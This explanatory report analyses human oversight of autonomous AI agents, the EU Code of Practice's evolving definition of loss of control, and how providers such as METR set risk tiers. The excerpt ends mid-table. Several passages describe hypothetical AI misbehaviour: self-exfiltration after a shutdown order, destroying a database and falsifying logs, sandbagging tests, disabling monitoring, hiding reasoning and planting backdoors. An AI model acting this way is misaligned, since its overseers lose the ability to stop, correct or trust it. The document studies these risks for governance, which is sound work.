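# Human oversight of autonomous AI models: how regulatory codes define the risk and whether the law should require oversight

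## What autonomous action and human oversight mean

Human oversight of AI means the arrangements by which people monitor an AI system and can intervene in its work, override it or stop it. Lawmakers have taken up the subject because general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and go into many products, now carry out long pieces of work without a person watching each step. The European Union, California and a number of financial and consumer regulators have written relevant texts, but they disagree about whether a person has to watch and define the danger differently. "Autonomy risk" is a useful umbrella term for the risk of serious harm from AI acting without effective human oversight, but the legal texts use other terms. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, for example, uses "loss of control", which concerns people's ability to direct, modify or shut down a model.

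### Models, systems and agents

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) presents the Secretary Agent, a hypothetical case in which the head of a research group hands her professional email over to an AI agent. The agent sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, turns down low-priority requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. It runs continuously and handles dozens of items an hour, whether she is at her desk, teaching or asleep.

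The agent is built around a model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a current AI model as trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) plus an architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses them). A model turns an input, such as text, into an output. It cannot send an email unless somebody builds a system around it by adding an interface and other components: here, a connection to the mailbox and calendar, a store of earlier correspondence, and settings for what the agent may do without permission.

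This system becomes an agent when it runs in a loop. Software passes the model a new message and a list of available tools. The model produces an instruction, such as to look up Thursday in the calendar. The software executes it and returns the result to the model, which produces the next instruction. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many such steps and acts through tools. EU law has no separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission considers the existing definitions of model and system sufficient to cover them, though it calls its thinking "only preliminary".

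The AI Act gives providers and deployers different duties. Under *Article 3*, as published by the European Commission, a provider develops a model or system and places it on the market, while a deployer uses a system under its own authority. One company might supply the model behind the Secretary Agent, another might build the email product, and a university might use it. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that such an agent creates two regulated objects, the model and the system, with different companies answerable for each. The university is answerable as the deployer. Someone who runs the same agent on her private mail is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

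It can be hard to settle whether a fault lies in a model or in the system built around it. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the system rather than the underlying model because the application's own components had drawn out the behaviour. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, partly over the data used to train its model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. This changed the system, but the disputed data may have remained in the model.

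### What "autonomy" can refer to

People use "autonomy" to mean an ability of the model, a setting that somebody chooses, or how closely anyone is watching the model. Much confusion in the policy debate comes from switching between these meanings.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures something close to the ability to act autonomously. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, each with an estimate of how long a skilled person needs to complete it. For each AI agent, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from that human time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the chance is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the work, and METR warns against reading it as the length of time an agent can act alone, since agents typically finish much faster than people do. In May 2026 METR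 added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement", and argue that developers can choose it separately from capability. For example, a very capable agent has low autonomy if it has to ask before every action, and an agent that can only do arithmetic has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background. They focus on developers, but deployers and users can often change an agent's level of autonomy too.

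Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats autonomy as something that emerges from the model's behaviour, the product's design and the user's habits, "not a fixed property of a model or system". The company timed how long Claude Code, its programming agent, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, whereas gains in ability alone should have produced jumps. Anthropic infers that users were also letting the agent run for longer for other reasons, including growing trust.

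In the research-group head's case, the agent's abilities, its settings and her actual attention can conflict. Her agent may contain a model that could manage the whole mailbox, and she may have set it to ask before sending anything, but she may then approve forty requests over lunch without reading them. A rule about abilities would cover her agent even though its setting is strict, while a rule about settings would allow it because it asks for approval. Only a rule about actual attention would identify the problem, and checking compliance with that rule would take evidence of how she reviews requests during her working day.

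### How the AI Act uses the word

Article 3(1) of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 statute on AI, defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system pursues stated or unstated objectives and works out from its input how to produce outputs, such as forecasts, text, recommendations or decisions, that can affect physical or digital environments. It may also adapt after deployment, but need not. Recital 12, in the Act's preamble, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and the capability to operate without human intervention.

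The autonomy condition is a low bar. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interprets it as excluding only systems that work solely under full manual control. A system that needs a person to supply every input still qualifies if it generates the output by itself. The Commission's examples of AI systems include an email spam filter, so the definition does not distinguish a spam filter from an agent that answers email all night. The definition only determines which systems the AI Act covers. The degree of autonomy matters later, when the provider of a high-risk system works out suitable oversight measures, as Article 14 requires.

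The Act also uses "autonomy" in more than one sense. The phrase "designed to operate" describes a setting, while "capability" describes an ability. The European Commission notes that, elsewhere in the Act, a model's level of autonomy can be decisive in classifying it as a model with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model on its own has no user or approval settings, so its autonomy must be a property of the model itself, most naturally its ability. The definition does not depend on whether anyone is actually watching.

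### A scale based on the user's role

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea equipment, and notes that the later developed levels of driving automation show how a scale can serve as a basis for regulation. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), some scales for AI agents grade the agent's performance on tasks, some grade the agent's role, and some grade the user's role.

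Feng and colleagues' scale belongs to the last group, and the TrustX framework has adopted it. To show that the levels do not depend on capability, Feng and colleagues keep the model, the tools and the computer the same and, at every level, have the user ask the agent for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level and user's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user can still do |
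|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports when asked | Plans and runs the whole job |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works on its share of the tasks | Edits the plan and takes over the agent's work at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Leads the work and asks for preferences and expertise | Pauses the agent and requests changes, perhaps without a way to take over |
| 4. Approver | Works alone until it meets a login screen, another obstacle or a consequential action | Supplies what is missing, and approves or refuses |
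| 5. Observer | Produces the full report and works around every obstacle | Reads the activity log and can press an emergency off-switch |

The fourth level matters most for law because it depends on approval triggers, which are conditions, such as a payment above a set sum, under which the agent must wait for a person's consent. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential, and that a bored user may approve everything. They also observe that if a level 4 agent needs only a single click to produce a risky result, its risk is similar to that of a level 5 agent, which needs no click.

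A regulator who wanted to use the scale would face two further problems. Feng and colleagues count other AI agents as possible users, so an agent can be rated level 4 when another machine approves its actions, and even a low level does not guarantee that a human is involved. Their proposed test also seems to blur their distinction between autonomy and capability. The agent first runs without help, then with increasing user involvement until it passes a set success rate, and its level depends on how much involvement it needed. An agent that succeeds unaided is rated level 5, so the rating looks much like a measure of capability.

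The scale also doesn't cover how much damage an agent can do. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) add a separate scale for that, which they call agency. It runs from drafting text on supplied material to taking actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. An agent that scans new legislation around the clock but can only read its sources has high autonomy but little power to do harm. So restricting an agent's tools can sometimes substitute for human oversight.

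### Forms of human oversight

In the most direct form of oversight, often called "human in the loop", a person approves each action before it happens. Approval need not cover every action, however. Safin and Balta distinguish checkpoints, where the agent always stops at a step fixed in advance, from escalation, where it stops when it judges that it should not continue. A checkpoint is easy to audit because everyone knows where the agent should stop. Escalation suits cases that nobody foresaw, but it depends on the agent recognising them. Requiring approval for every action would defeat the purpose of the Secretary Agent, because its owner would again have to deal with dozens of items an hour.

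She could instead let the agent run and keep the power to interrupt it, an arrangement called human on the loop. Programmers seem to move in this direction with practice, according to Anthropic's figures. New users of Claude Code let it run with no manual approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic concludes that it is too early for the law to prescribe particular forms of involvement, and that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety.

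That conclusion deserves some caution because Anthropic sells the product that such a rule would slow down. An interruption shows that a user was paying attention at that moment, but she may still have missed the errors that mattered. Programming is also unusually easy to check, as the company acknowledges, because users can run the code. In the company's wider data, from customers' own agents, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

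Reviewing logs and results afterwards takes less attention, and it can reveal a pattern that no single action would show, such as an agent sharing slightly too much about unpublished results for a month. But the review comes too late to keep those results private. Baum and colleagues therefore want people to do more before the agent starts, by setting rules, limits and conditions for escalation, and to revise these after each inspection. They see this as a complement to live intervention.

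Oversight can also apply to the organisation rather than the action. An auditor or public authority may examine how a company tests its models, who can halt a release and what happens after an accident, without seeing an agent at work. Baum and colleagues distinguish such audits and governance from human oversight, which they say takes place while the system is running. This distinction is worth keeping because a company can have excellent procedures on paper while nobody monitors its agents, and a law that requires those procedures does not necessarily require monitoring.

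### Statutes, codes and guidance

The texts on these matters also differ in legal force. Statutes are binding, including the AI Act, which is an EU regulation. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing it together with national authorities on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A statute's recitals are not binding on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the binding articles.

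In its questions and answers on the Code of Practice, the European Commission states that the voluntary Code, which independent experts drafted, "does not impose obligations". The obligations come from the Act, and the Code offers providers of general-purpose AI models one accepted way to show that they meet them. A provider that does not sign must still comply and show this by other means. According to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright in another adequate way. Calling the Code voluntary is accurate but a little misleading, because providers can be fined for breaching the obligations it covers.

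Guidance is weaker still, since it only tells companies how an authority understands the law. The Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system state that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Companies follow guidance anyway because it indicates how the enforcer is likely to act, but a court may disagree with it.

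A dry clause in a statute may therefore create a heavy duty of oversight, even if a more strongly worded passage elsewhere may create none. For each text, the questions are whether the risk is a model that people can no longer stop or an ordinary agent that does harm while nobody is watching, and whether the law should require a person to oversee the model or agent.

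## How the EU Code of Practice defines loss of control

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Read literally, this definition excludes an ordinary agent that does harm while nobody is watching. The drafters arrived at it after rewriting the description three times between November 2024 and July 2025, and for almost three months they officially called the risk "loss of human oversight".

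### From recital 110 to the final text

The binding articles of the AI Act name few specific dangers. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Article 3(65) defines these as risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market. The definition mentions health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, but does not mention loss of control.

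The examples are in *Recital 110*, part of the Act's preamble. It notes that international approaches have drawn attention to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which concern models that pursue something other than what people want. It separately mentions the risk of models copying themselves or training other models. The preamble, which was written before the Code, also lists a model's level of autonomy and its access to tools among the conditions that influence systemic risk.

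Thirteen independent experts led the work of turning this into a usable list for the Code, and the European Commission counts over 1,400 participants and 1,600 written submissions. The EU's AI Office published the first draft on 14 November 2024, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Loss of control took up a single line in that draft, about the "inability to control powerful autonomous general-purpose AI models". The drafters listed the use of models to automate AI research separately, because it could speed up development and lead to unpredictable new models. They did not explain what control consists of, who might lose it or what harm would follow.

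The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, renamed the risk "loss of human oversight" and described it as the "inability to oversee and control powerful autonomous general-purpose AI". It added threats to public safety or the realisation of other systemic risks as consequences. It also removed the separate entry for automated AI research and listed such research among the capabilities through which the risk could arise. Adding "oversee" widened the definition to cover seeing what a model is doing as well as being able to change it. Because the definition joins "oversee" and "control" with "and", it is unclear whether losing only one of them would meet it.

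The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) restored the name "loss of control" in March 2025, explaining that stakeholders had found it clearer. The description still included oversight, referring to the "inability to oversee and control" autonomous models. The draft dropped the word "powerful", raised the consequences to "large-scale safety or security threats" and listed more of the model characteristics involved, such as self-replication and resistance to goal modification. It also added that loss of control could begin with technical failures, deliberate modification of a model or attempts to bypass its safeguards.

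The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), which announced this version, gave May as the due date for the final Code, but it came out in July. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part of the final Code, contains the definition that now applies. The definition covers risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The chapter lists misalignment, deception, self-replication, power-seeking and the autonomous creation of other AI models among the possible sources of such risks.

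| Text | Name of the risk | What people lose | Place of automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recital 110 | No name | Control, in unspecified ways | Models training other models are a separate concern |
| First draft, November 2024 | Loss of control | Control | A separate risk |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Loss of human oversight | Oversight and control | A capability within the risk |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Loss of control | Oversight and control | A capability within the risk |
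| Final text, July 2025 | Loss of control | The ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down | A possible cause |

The final wording is much easier to work with because an evaluator can tell a model to stop, or try to retrain it, and see whether it complies, whereas nobody could design a test for "issues related to the inability to control". But the final wording also dropped "oversee", along with "autonomous" and the reference to deliberate modification. The drafters attached notes on their changes to the second and third drafts but not to the final text, so their reason has to be inferred. A plausible one is that they saw no need to put oversight in the definition because the same appendix already included the level of human oversight elsewhere, as a source of risk.

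The definition does not specify which humans must lose control. If thieves copy a model, its provider cannot shut down that copy, but the thieves can. A provider that publishes a model's parameters cannot recall the copies, though each user can shut down their own. The causes in the definition all concern the model's characteristics and behaviour, which suggests that it is meant for a model that escapes everyone's control. The Code lists theft and release strategies separately, as sources of risk.

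### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

Appendix 1 of the Code's safety and security chapter distinguishes risks from their sources. The chapter's glossary defines a source as a factor that might give rise to systemic risk, alone or together with other factors. The appendix groups sources into capabilities, propensities and affordances.

Capabilities are what a model can do. The fourteen entries include operating autonomously, planning over long periods, using tools, evading human oversight, and copying or improving itself. Propensities are what a model tends to do, and the ten entries include misalignment with human intent, collusion with other AI models and "harmful resistance to goal modification". The distinction matters because a model that can evade its overseers may never try to, and one that resists every change to its goals may still be easy to overrule.

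Affordances are what a model's configuration and surroundings allow it to do. The appendix groups them with other contextual sources of risk, such as how the provider releases the model, how many people use it and which tools it can access. The group also includes the "level of human oversight", for which the appendix gives the degree of model autonomy as an example.

The Secretary Agent, the hypothetical email agent from the previous section, shows how the sources combine. Its model may be able to work all night without help, and may tend to carry on with a task after being told to drop it. Its owner may have switched off the approval requests and connected the agent to a payment account. None of these facts alone amounts to loss of control, but together they could make her instruction to stop ineffective. Even then, a failure affecting a single mailbox would be far too small for the Code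 to cover.

The appendix therefore lists autonomy as a source of risk twice, once as an ability of the model and once as a feature of how people use it. A provider can measure the ability in its own tests, but use depends largely on deployers and users whom the provider may never meet. The chapter asks signatories to consider the surrounding system only as far as they can reasonably foresee it.

The drafters moved towards this separation gradually. In November 2024 they titled the list of abilities "dangerous model capabilities". In December they dropped "dangerous" and explained that capabilities "are not risks in themselves", since many are also useful. In March they inserted "harmful" before "resistance to goal modification", presumably because a model should resist some attempts to change its goals, such as a criminal's. In the final text they changed "autonomy" to "capabilities to operate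 autonomously".

The final definition of loss of control omits evasion of oversight, which the third draft's description mentioned. But it does mention deception, which the glossary defines as any behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs, including when a model evades oversight by noticing a test and deliberately underperforming. The final definition therefore still covers a model that hides from its overseers.

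The appendix ends with the four risks that every signatory has to treat as systemic: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The next section covers the risk tiers and mitigations that determine what a provider must then do about them. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker called the lists of risk sources "pretty state-of-the-art" and said they were the best the speaker had seen.

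### A model that people could stop but do not watch

Suppose a company lets an agent maintain its software over a weekend. Several employees can cut off the agent's access at any moment, and its model would obey an order to stop, but nobody is monitoring it. On Sunday the agent deletes the customer database while trying to repair a fault. On Monday morning an employee shuts it down in seconds.

People were able to direct, modify and shut down the model all weekend, but they did not do so. This was not a loss of control under the plain wording of the Code, however serious the damage was.

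The December 2024 draft would probably not have covered the case either. It described the risk as an *inability* to oversee, and the company was able to oversee its agent, even though the draft's name for the risk, "loss of human oversight", seems to fit that weekend. No version defined the risk as people failing to pay attention. The final text left out a different situation, in which people can switch the model off but cannot follow what it is doing, perhaps because it takes thousands of steps an hour or writes code that no employee understands. "Inability to oversee" described that situation well, apart from the unfortunate "and", whereas under the final wording somebody has to argue for including it.

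The argument would rest on the word "reliably". To stop a model in time, a person has to know that something is going wrong. If an agent can do its damage in four minutes and the first alert reaches an engineer after an hour, the engineer can't shut it down in time to prevent the damage. The Code gives this reading some support. Appendix 1 lists speed among the characteristics that contribute to systemic risk, because harm may outpace mitigations, and a recital calls for interpreting the Code in light of its purpose.

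Still, "reliably" more naturally describes whether a model responds when people try to control it. If a model counted as out of control merely because nobody was watching it, so would a large share of the agents now in use, including many that obey every instruction, and the category would no longer single out the models the drafters were worried about. The narrower reading is more convincing when somebody could have watched the model but didn't. The question seems open when a model works too fast or too obscurely for anyone to supervise.

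The answer would change if the agent had falsified its logs so that the employees saw nothing unusual. That would count as deception, which is one of the causes the Code's definition lists. The damage and the empty office would be the same, but the model's conduct would bring the case closer to the definition, regardless of the company's negligence.

Even then, the event would have to be systemic. Appendix 1 requires a risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, to have a significant impact on the EU market and to be able to spread at scale. One lost database does not meet that standard, but the same fault might if it occurred in a model that thousands of companies leave unattended. The provider would then have to consider it as a risk of major accidents or a risk to critical infrastructure, two of the examples that signatories must draw upon when they look for further systemic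 risks. Missing oversight can therefore matter a good deal in a provider's analysis, even though it is not itself the risk that the provider has to prevent.

### The objection that the risk was speculative

Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, objected to the list of risks from the start. Its *EU AI Act* (2024), published a week before the second draft, called loss of control "a speculative notion without a clear definition or threat model". A threat model sets out the steps that would lead to a harm. Hugging Face also argued that automated AI research was neither a risk nor a hazard, and at best a factor in other risks.

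Hugging Face was right to criticize the definition in the draft it reviewed, because one line about "issues related to the inability to control" gave providers almost nothing to assess. Later drafts improved the definition. They also treated automated AI research roughly as Hugging Face had wanted, as a capability and a possible cause of loss of control, although the drafters did not attribute this change to the company's comments.

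Disagreement about the term has continued since the Code was drafted, however. In a report for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Pistillo (2025) counts the Code, California's SB 53 and a US Senate bill among several recent legal frameworks that address loss of control. Yet in *All Governances Papers*, which introduces the report, Apollo writes that policymakers have to act without "an actionable, shared understanding" of what the term means. Apollo's assessment carries some weight because the organisation takes the danger seriously and wants governments to prepare for it.

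The Code still lacks a detailed threat model for loss of control. Its definition lists possible causes but does not explain how any of them could lead to disaster. Providers must instead model the pathways by which each systemic risk might materialise. This is defensible because providers know their models best, but it also means that companies with a commercial interest in the answer write the scenarios. Hugging Face had complained that a few large developers were already choosing, framing and measuring the risks without outside scrutiny.

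Hugging Face also questioned how likely loss of control was. Its comments on the third draft, *EU AI Act* (2025), described it as "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. Events of 2026 bear directly on that claim, including the breach of Hugging Face itself by OpenAI models. The company also dismissed the research that the drafters had cited, because most of it came from AI companies that did not disclose enough about the systems they had tested. It suggested moving loss of control to the list of optional risks for two years, until the next review of the Code, so that large developers could keep studying it while small ones would not have to.

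The drafters relied partly on the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act on a serious danger before the science is complete. In a recital, they apply it particularly to systemic risks with missing or poor data, and ask signatories to extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption. This answers the charge of speculation well, because a rule that required proof of uncontrollable models would come too late to prevent the first one. It is less helpful to a small developer that has to show it has done enough. Hugging Face argued that nobody can prove due diligence without a scientific consensus, and that well-funded companies will manage to produce something that looks like it.

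The second draft also set out practical criteria for selecting risks. Major international frameworks, such as guidance from the OECD, the United Nations and the G7's Hiroshima process, had to recognise the risk sufficiently. Model providers had to be able to assess it or develop ways of doing so, and existing work had to show that at least some aspects of it could be assessed. Loss of control arguably met each of these criteria, but the last is a modest requirement, and much of the evidence for meeting it came from the large developers whose influence worried Hugging Face. The drafters removed the practical criteria from the third draft, explaining that they might change and might depend on each signatory's situation.

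The drafters' remaining answer was that few companies would carry the burden, because they assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under the rules for systemic risk. Hugging Face doubted this, since small teams were increasingly building very capable models. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting gave that doubt some support in a statement published with the final text. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the Act's threshold for training computation within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold. The objection about science fiction will weaken over time, but the objection about small developers will become stronger unless the Commission makes that update.

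Hugging Face's alternative list deserves more attention than it received, because it would have covered the unattended weekend. The company thought the main danger was unintentional harm from deploying immature systems at enormous scale. Its first proposed category was inappropriate deployment in critical settings, which could lead to a worldwide outage caused by faulty AI-generated code, similar to the one that followed a failure at the security company CrowdStrike in 2024. Such harm could happen because people trusted a capable model too much, even if the model never resisted human control.

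### Fundamental rights and the choice of risks

Civil-society organisations had a different complaint, which was that the list left out risks to fundamental rights. The first two drafts included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory had to address. The third draft moved it, with privacy and other fundamental rights, to an appendix of risks for potential consideration, while loss of control stayed on the main list. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in the drafting, warned that the text was moving further from the protection of fundamental rights. In a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025), civil-society groups protested that rights now appeared only "on an informational basis".

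The drafters said the risks they had moved were serious, but that other laws and other parts of the AI Act were better suited to address them. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) finds gaps in each of those laws. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. How data protection law applies to a model has to be assessed case by case. Most of the AI Act's own safeguards for rights apply to AI systems, and a system can contain one of the most advanced models without falling into any regulated category.

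Some risks can go unmanaged even when a system is regulated. Suppose a recruitment tool has a bias that comes from the model inside it. The tool's provider has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by providing technical information, and it may have no way to change the model. The company that could change the model has no corresponding duty under the Code unless it decides that the bias is a systemic risk. CDT makes a strong case on this point, and the drafters' short explanation does not answer it.

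International recognition cannot explain why the drafters kept loss of control and moved discrimination, because both risks are recognised. Recital 110 mentions discrimination and problems of control in the same sentence. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review that began with 1,781 documents and analysed 86 papers, includes both structural discrimination and loss of control among its 13 categories of systemic risk. The review shows which risks researchers discuss, but it is weak evidence of how likely those risks are.

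The real reason was that the drafters read Article 3(65) as requiring a systemic risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Weaker models also discriminate, but a model would presumably have to be very capable to defeat attempts to shut it down. CDT considered this reading too narrow. It argued that a model's reach should also count, and cited research in which larger models understood African American English better but could become more prejudiced against its speakers. The study suggests that some discrimination grows with capability. Still, the drafters' reading fits the statute more naturally, because Article 3(65) requires every systemic risk to be specific to those capabilities and mentions reach only to explain how a risk might affect the market.

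The final text addressed some of the critics' objections. Fundamental rights are now one of five types of risk that signatories must consider, discrimination and privacy are among the examples they must draw on, and the list of capabilities now includes those that could cause persistent and serious infringements of rights. But the final text did not restore discrimination to the list of four risks. A provider must address loss of control in every model the chapter covers, but discrimination only if its own analysis finds that the risk is systemic.

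## What the Code requires: company thresholds instead of human oversight

A provider that has signed the Code's safety and security chapter must choose and write down its own thresholds for how capable a model may become before it needs stronger safeguards, test whether the model has reached them, and justify its decisions to the EU's AI Office. No measure in the chapter requires the provider, or anyone else, to oversee what a model does.

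The measures mention oversight mostly in a corporate sense. Under Measure 8.1, signatories are to assign responsibility for "systemic risk oversight", for example to a risk committee of the board, which then supervises the company's procedures. A director could fully meet this responsibility without seeing a log of what an agent did. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which interprets this part of the Code, lists systemic risk oversight among four responsibilities that a provider must define and allocate.

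### From risk scenarios to incident reports

Suppose a provider is preparing a model that other companies will use to maintain their software. Under Measure 2.2, the provider develops scenarios for each systemic risk. One scenario for loss of control might be that the model is told to stop but copies itself to another server and keeps working. The provider decides how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed they should be.

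Measure 3.2 then requires tests that are at least state of the art, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Testers might put the model in a simulated network, order it to shut down and see what it does. The provider uses the results and other information to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Measure 3.4 allows the estimate to be a number or a label such as "moderate".

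Next the provider compares the model with its systemic risk tiers. Measure 4.1 requires these tiers to be measurable, be defined by the model's capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not reached. Propensities and other metrics can supplement capabilities but not replace them. The provider has to plan for the unreached tier, because its framework must describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. The provider must also leave a safety margin in case its tests understate the model's abilities or somebody gets round the safeguards.

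Measure 4.2 is the strictest part of the procedure. A signatory may develop, use or sell a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it has to withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. But the measure is only as strict as the test of what is acceptable, which the signatory wrote itself.

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "appropriate", which includes being robust enough against people who try to defeat them. It gives eight examples, such as filtering training data, teaching the model to refuse certain requests and releasing it to a few vetted users first. None of them is approval by a person. The closest examples are monitoring the model's inputs and outputs and providing incident-monitoring tools for groups of AI agents, and software can do both.

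Measure 3.5 requires the provider to keep gathering information about the model after release, including by monitoring it in any of the provider's own products that use it. This is the closest the Code comes to a duty of oversight, but its purpose is to check whether the risk is still acceptable. A provider could plausibly comply by analysing logs every few weeks, even if nobody could interrupt an agent while it works. The measure also requires providers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

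If something goes wrong, Measure 9.3 sets fixed deadlines for a first report to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities:

| Deadline | What the model's involvement led to |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own parameters |
| 10 days | A person's death |
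| 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights |

These deadlines are the most precise numbers in the chapter, and they apply only after harm has occurred. Each period starts when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement. For the unattended agent that deleted a customer database on a Sunday, the model's provider would probably have 15 days from hearing about the deletion, if the loss counted as serious harm to property. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. It must include the chain of events and a root cause analysis, which might reveal that nobody was watching the agent, but none of the required items directly concerns supervision.

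### Signatories and non-signatories

The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, which signed the whole Code, and xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had announced in July that it would not sign.

Under Article 55, a provider that has not signed the Code must demonstrate other adequate means of compliance for the Commission to assess. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, the Commission suggests that these companies compare their own measures with the Code's in a gap analysis, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. The Code therefore serves as a benchmark even for a company that rejected it. Signatories can show compliance more simply, because the Commission has said that enforcement will focus on whether they adhere to the Code.

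### How METR fills in the tiers

The Code does not specify what the tiers should contain. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, illustrates how a company might define them in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The draft is written as if by an imaginary developer and divides loss of control into two tiers, one for automated AI research and one for sabotage.

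In the November 2025 version, a model reaches the research tier if it can complete, half the time, realistic machine-learning projects that take experts at least 40 hours, or if it more than doubles researchers' speed. METR worries that such a model could help build better models, which would then build even better ones, faster than safety work and regulation could follow. The developer must therefore protect the model's parameters against theft, including by the model itself, before development begins. It must also tell governments and the public about the model's capabilities. Before using the model internally, the developer needs a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the model will not sabotage the company or trigger an unsafe acceleration. A governance board and an outside organisation must both approve it.

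The sabotage tier covers a model that could undermine the developer's own safety work, for instance by disabling monitoring or giving its successors hidden objectives. METR lists six signs, any one of which is enough to place a model in this tier. One is an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person more than eight hours, and another is evidence that the model conceals information in its written reasoning. The developer then has to restrict the model's permissions, monitor its reasoning automatically, search the company's own code for sabotage and "require human oversight for high-stakes decisions".

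That last requirement is METR's choice of safeguard, and it shows how human oversight can enter the Code indirectly. Measure 1.2 commits signatories to implement whatever their frameworks contain. If a company writes human oversight into its framework, the AI Office can ask whether the company provides it. A company that leaves oversight out has not committed to it, and one that includes it can later amend the framework, as long as it records how and why in a changelog.

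One of METR's example scenarios, from the August 2025 version, shows why a promise of oversight might not be enough. An AI model automates most of an AI company's research. People officially oversee the model, but its abilities are so advanced that they can follow only part of what it does, and the model wrote much of the monitoring software they depend on. It then has the opportunity to plant backdoors in models that governments and businesses use.

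The August version set the research tier at eight hours. Within three months, METR had raised it to 40 hours and had also raised the level of security required. A plausible reason is that the best models were getting close to eight hours, and a framework needs at least one tier beyond what a model can do. But METR's measurements are unreliable above 16 hours, so a developer who adopted the 40-hour tier would need longer tests or would have to use the second criterion and estimate how much its researchers had sped up. The Code requires a tier to be measurable and also requires one that hasn't been reached, and these requirements can conflict when models improve this fast.

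METR states that the Code does not prescribe these tiers, that the safeguards in its draft framework may be insufficient, and that it does not believe the framework is "state-of-the-art". The Code requires frameworks to be state-of-the-art, so in METR's own opinion, a company that copied the draft word for word would not meet that standard.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind measure

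Three of the leading developers publish their own thresholds. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July is voluntary, and the company covers legal requirements that go beyond it in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the framework that the Code requires. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from 17 April. The AI Office receives the unredacted frameworks, which may be more specific than the public versions.

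| Threshold | When a model reaches it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
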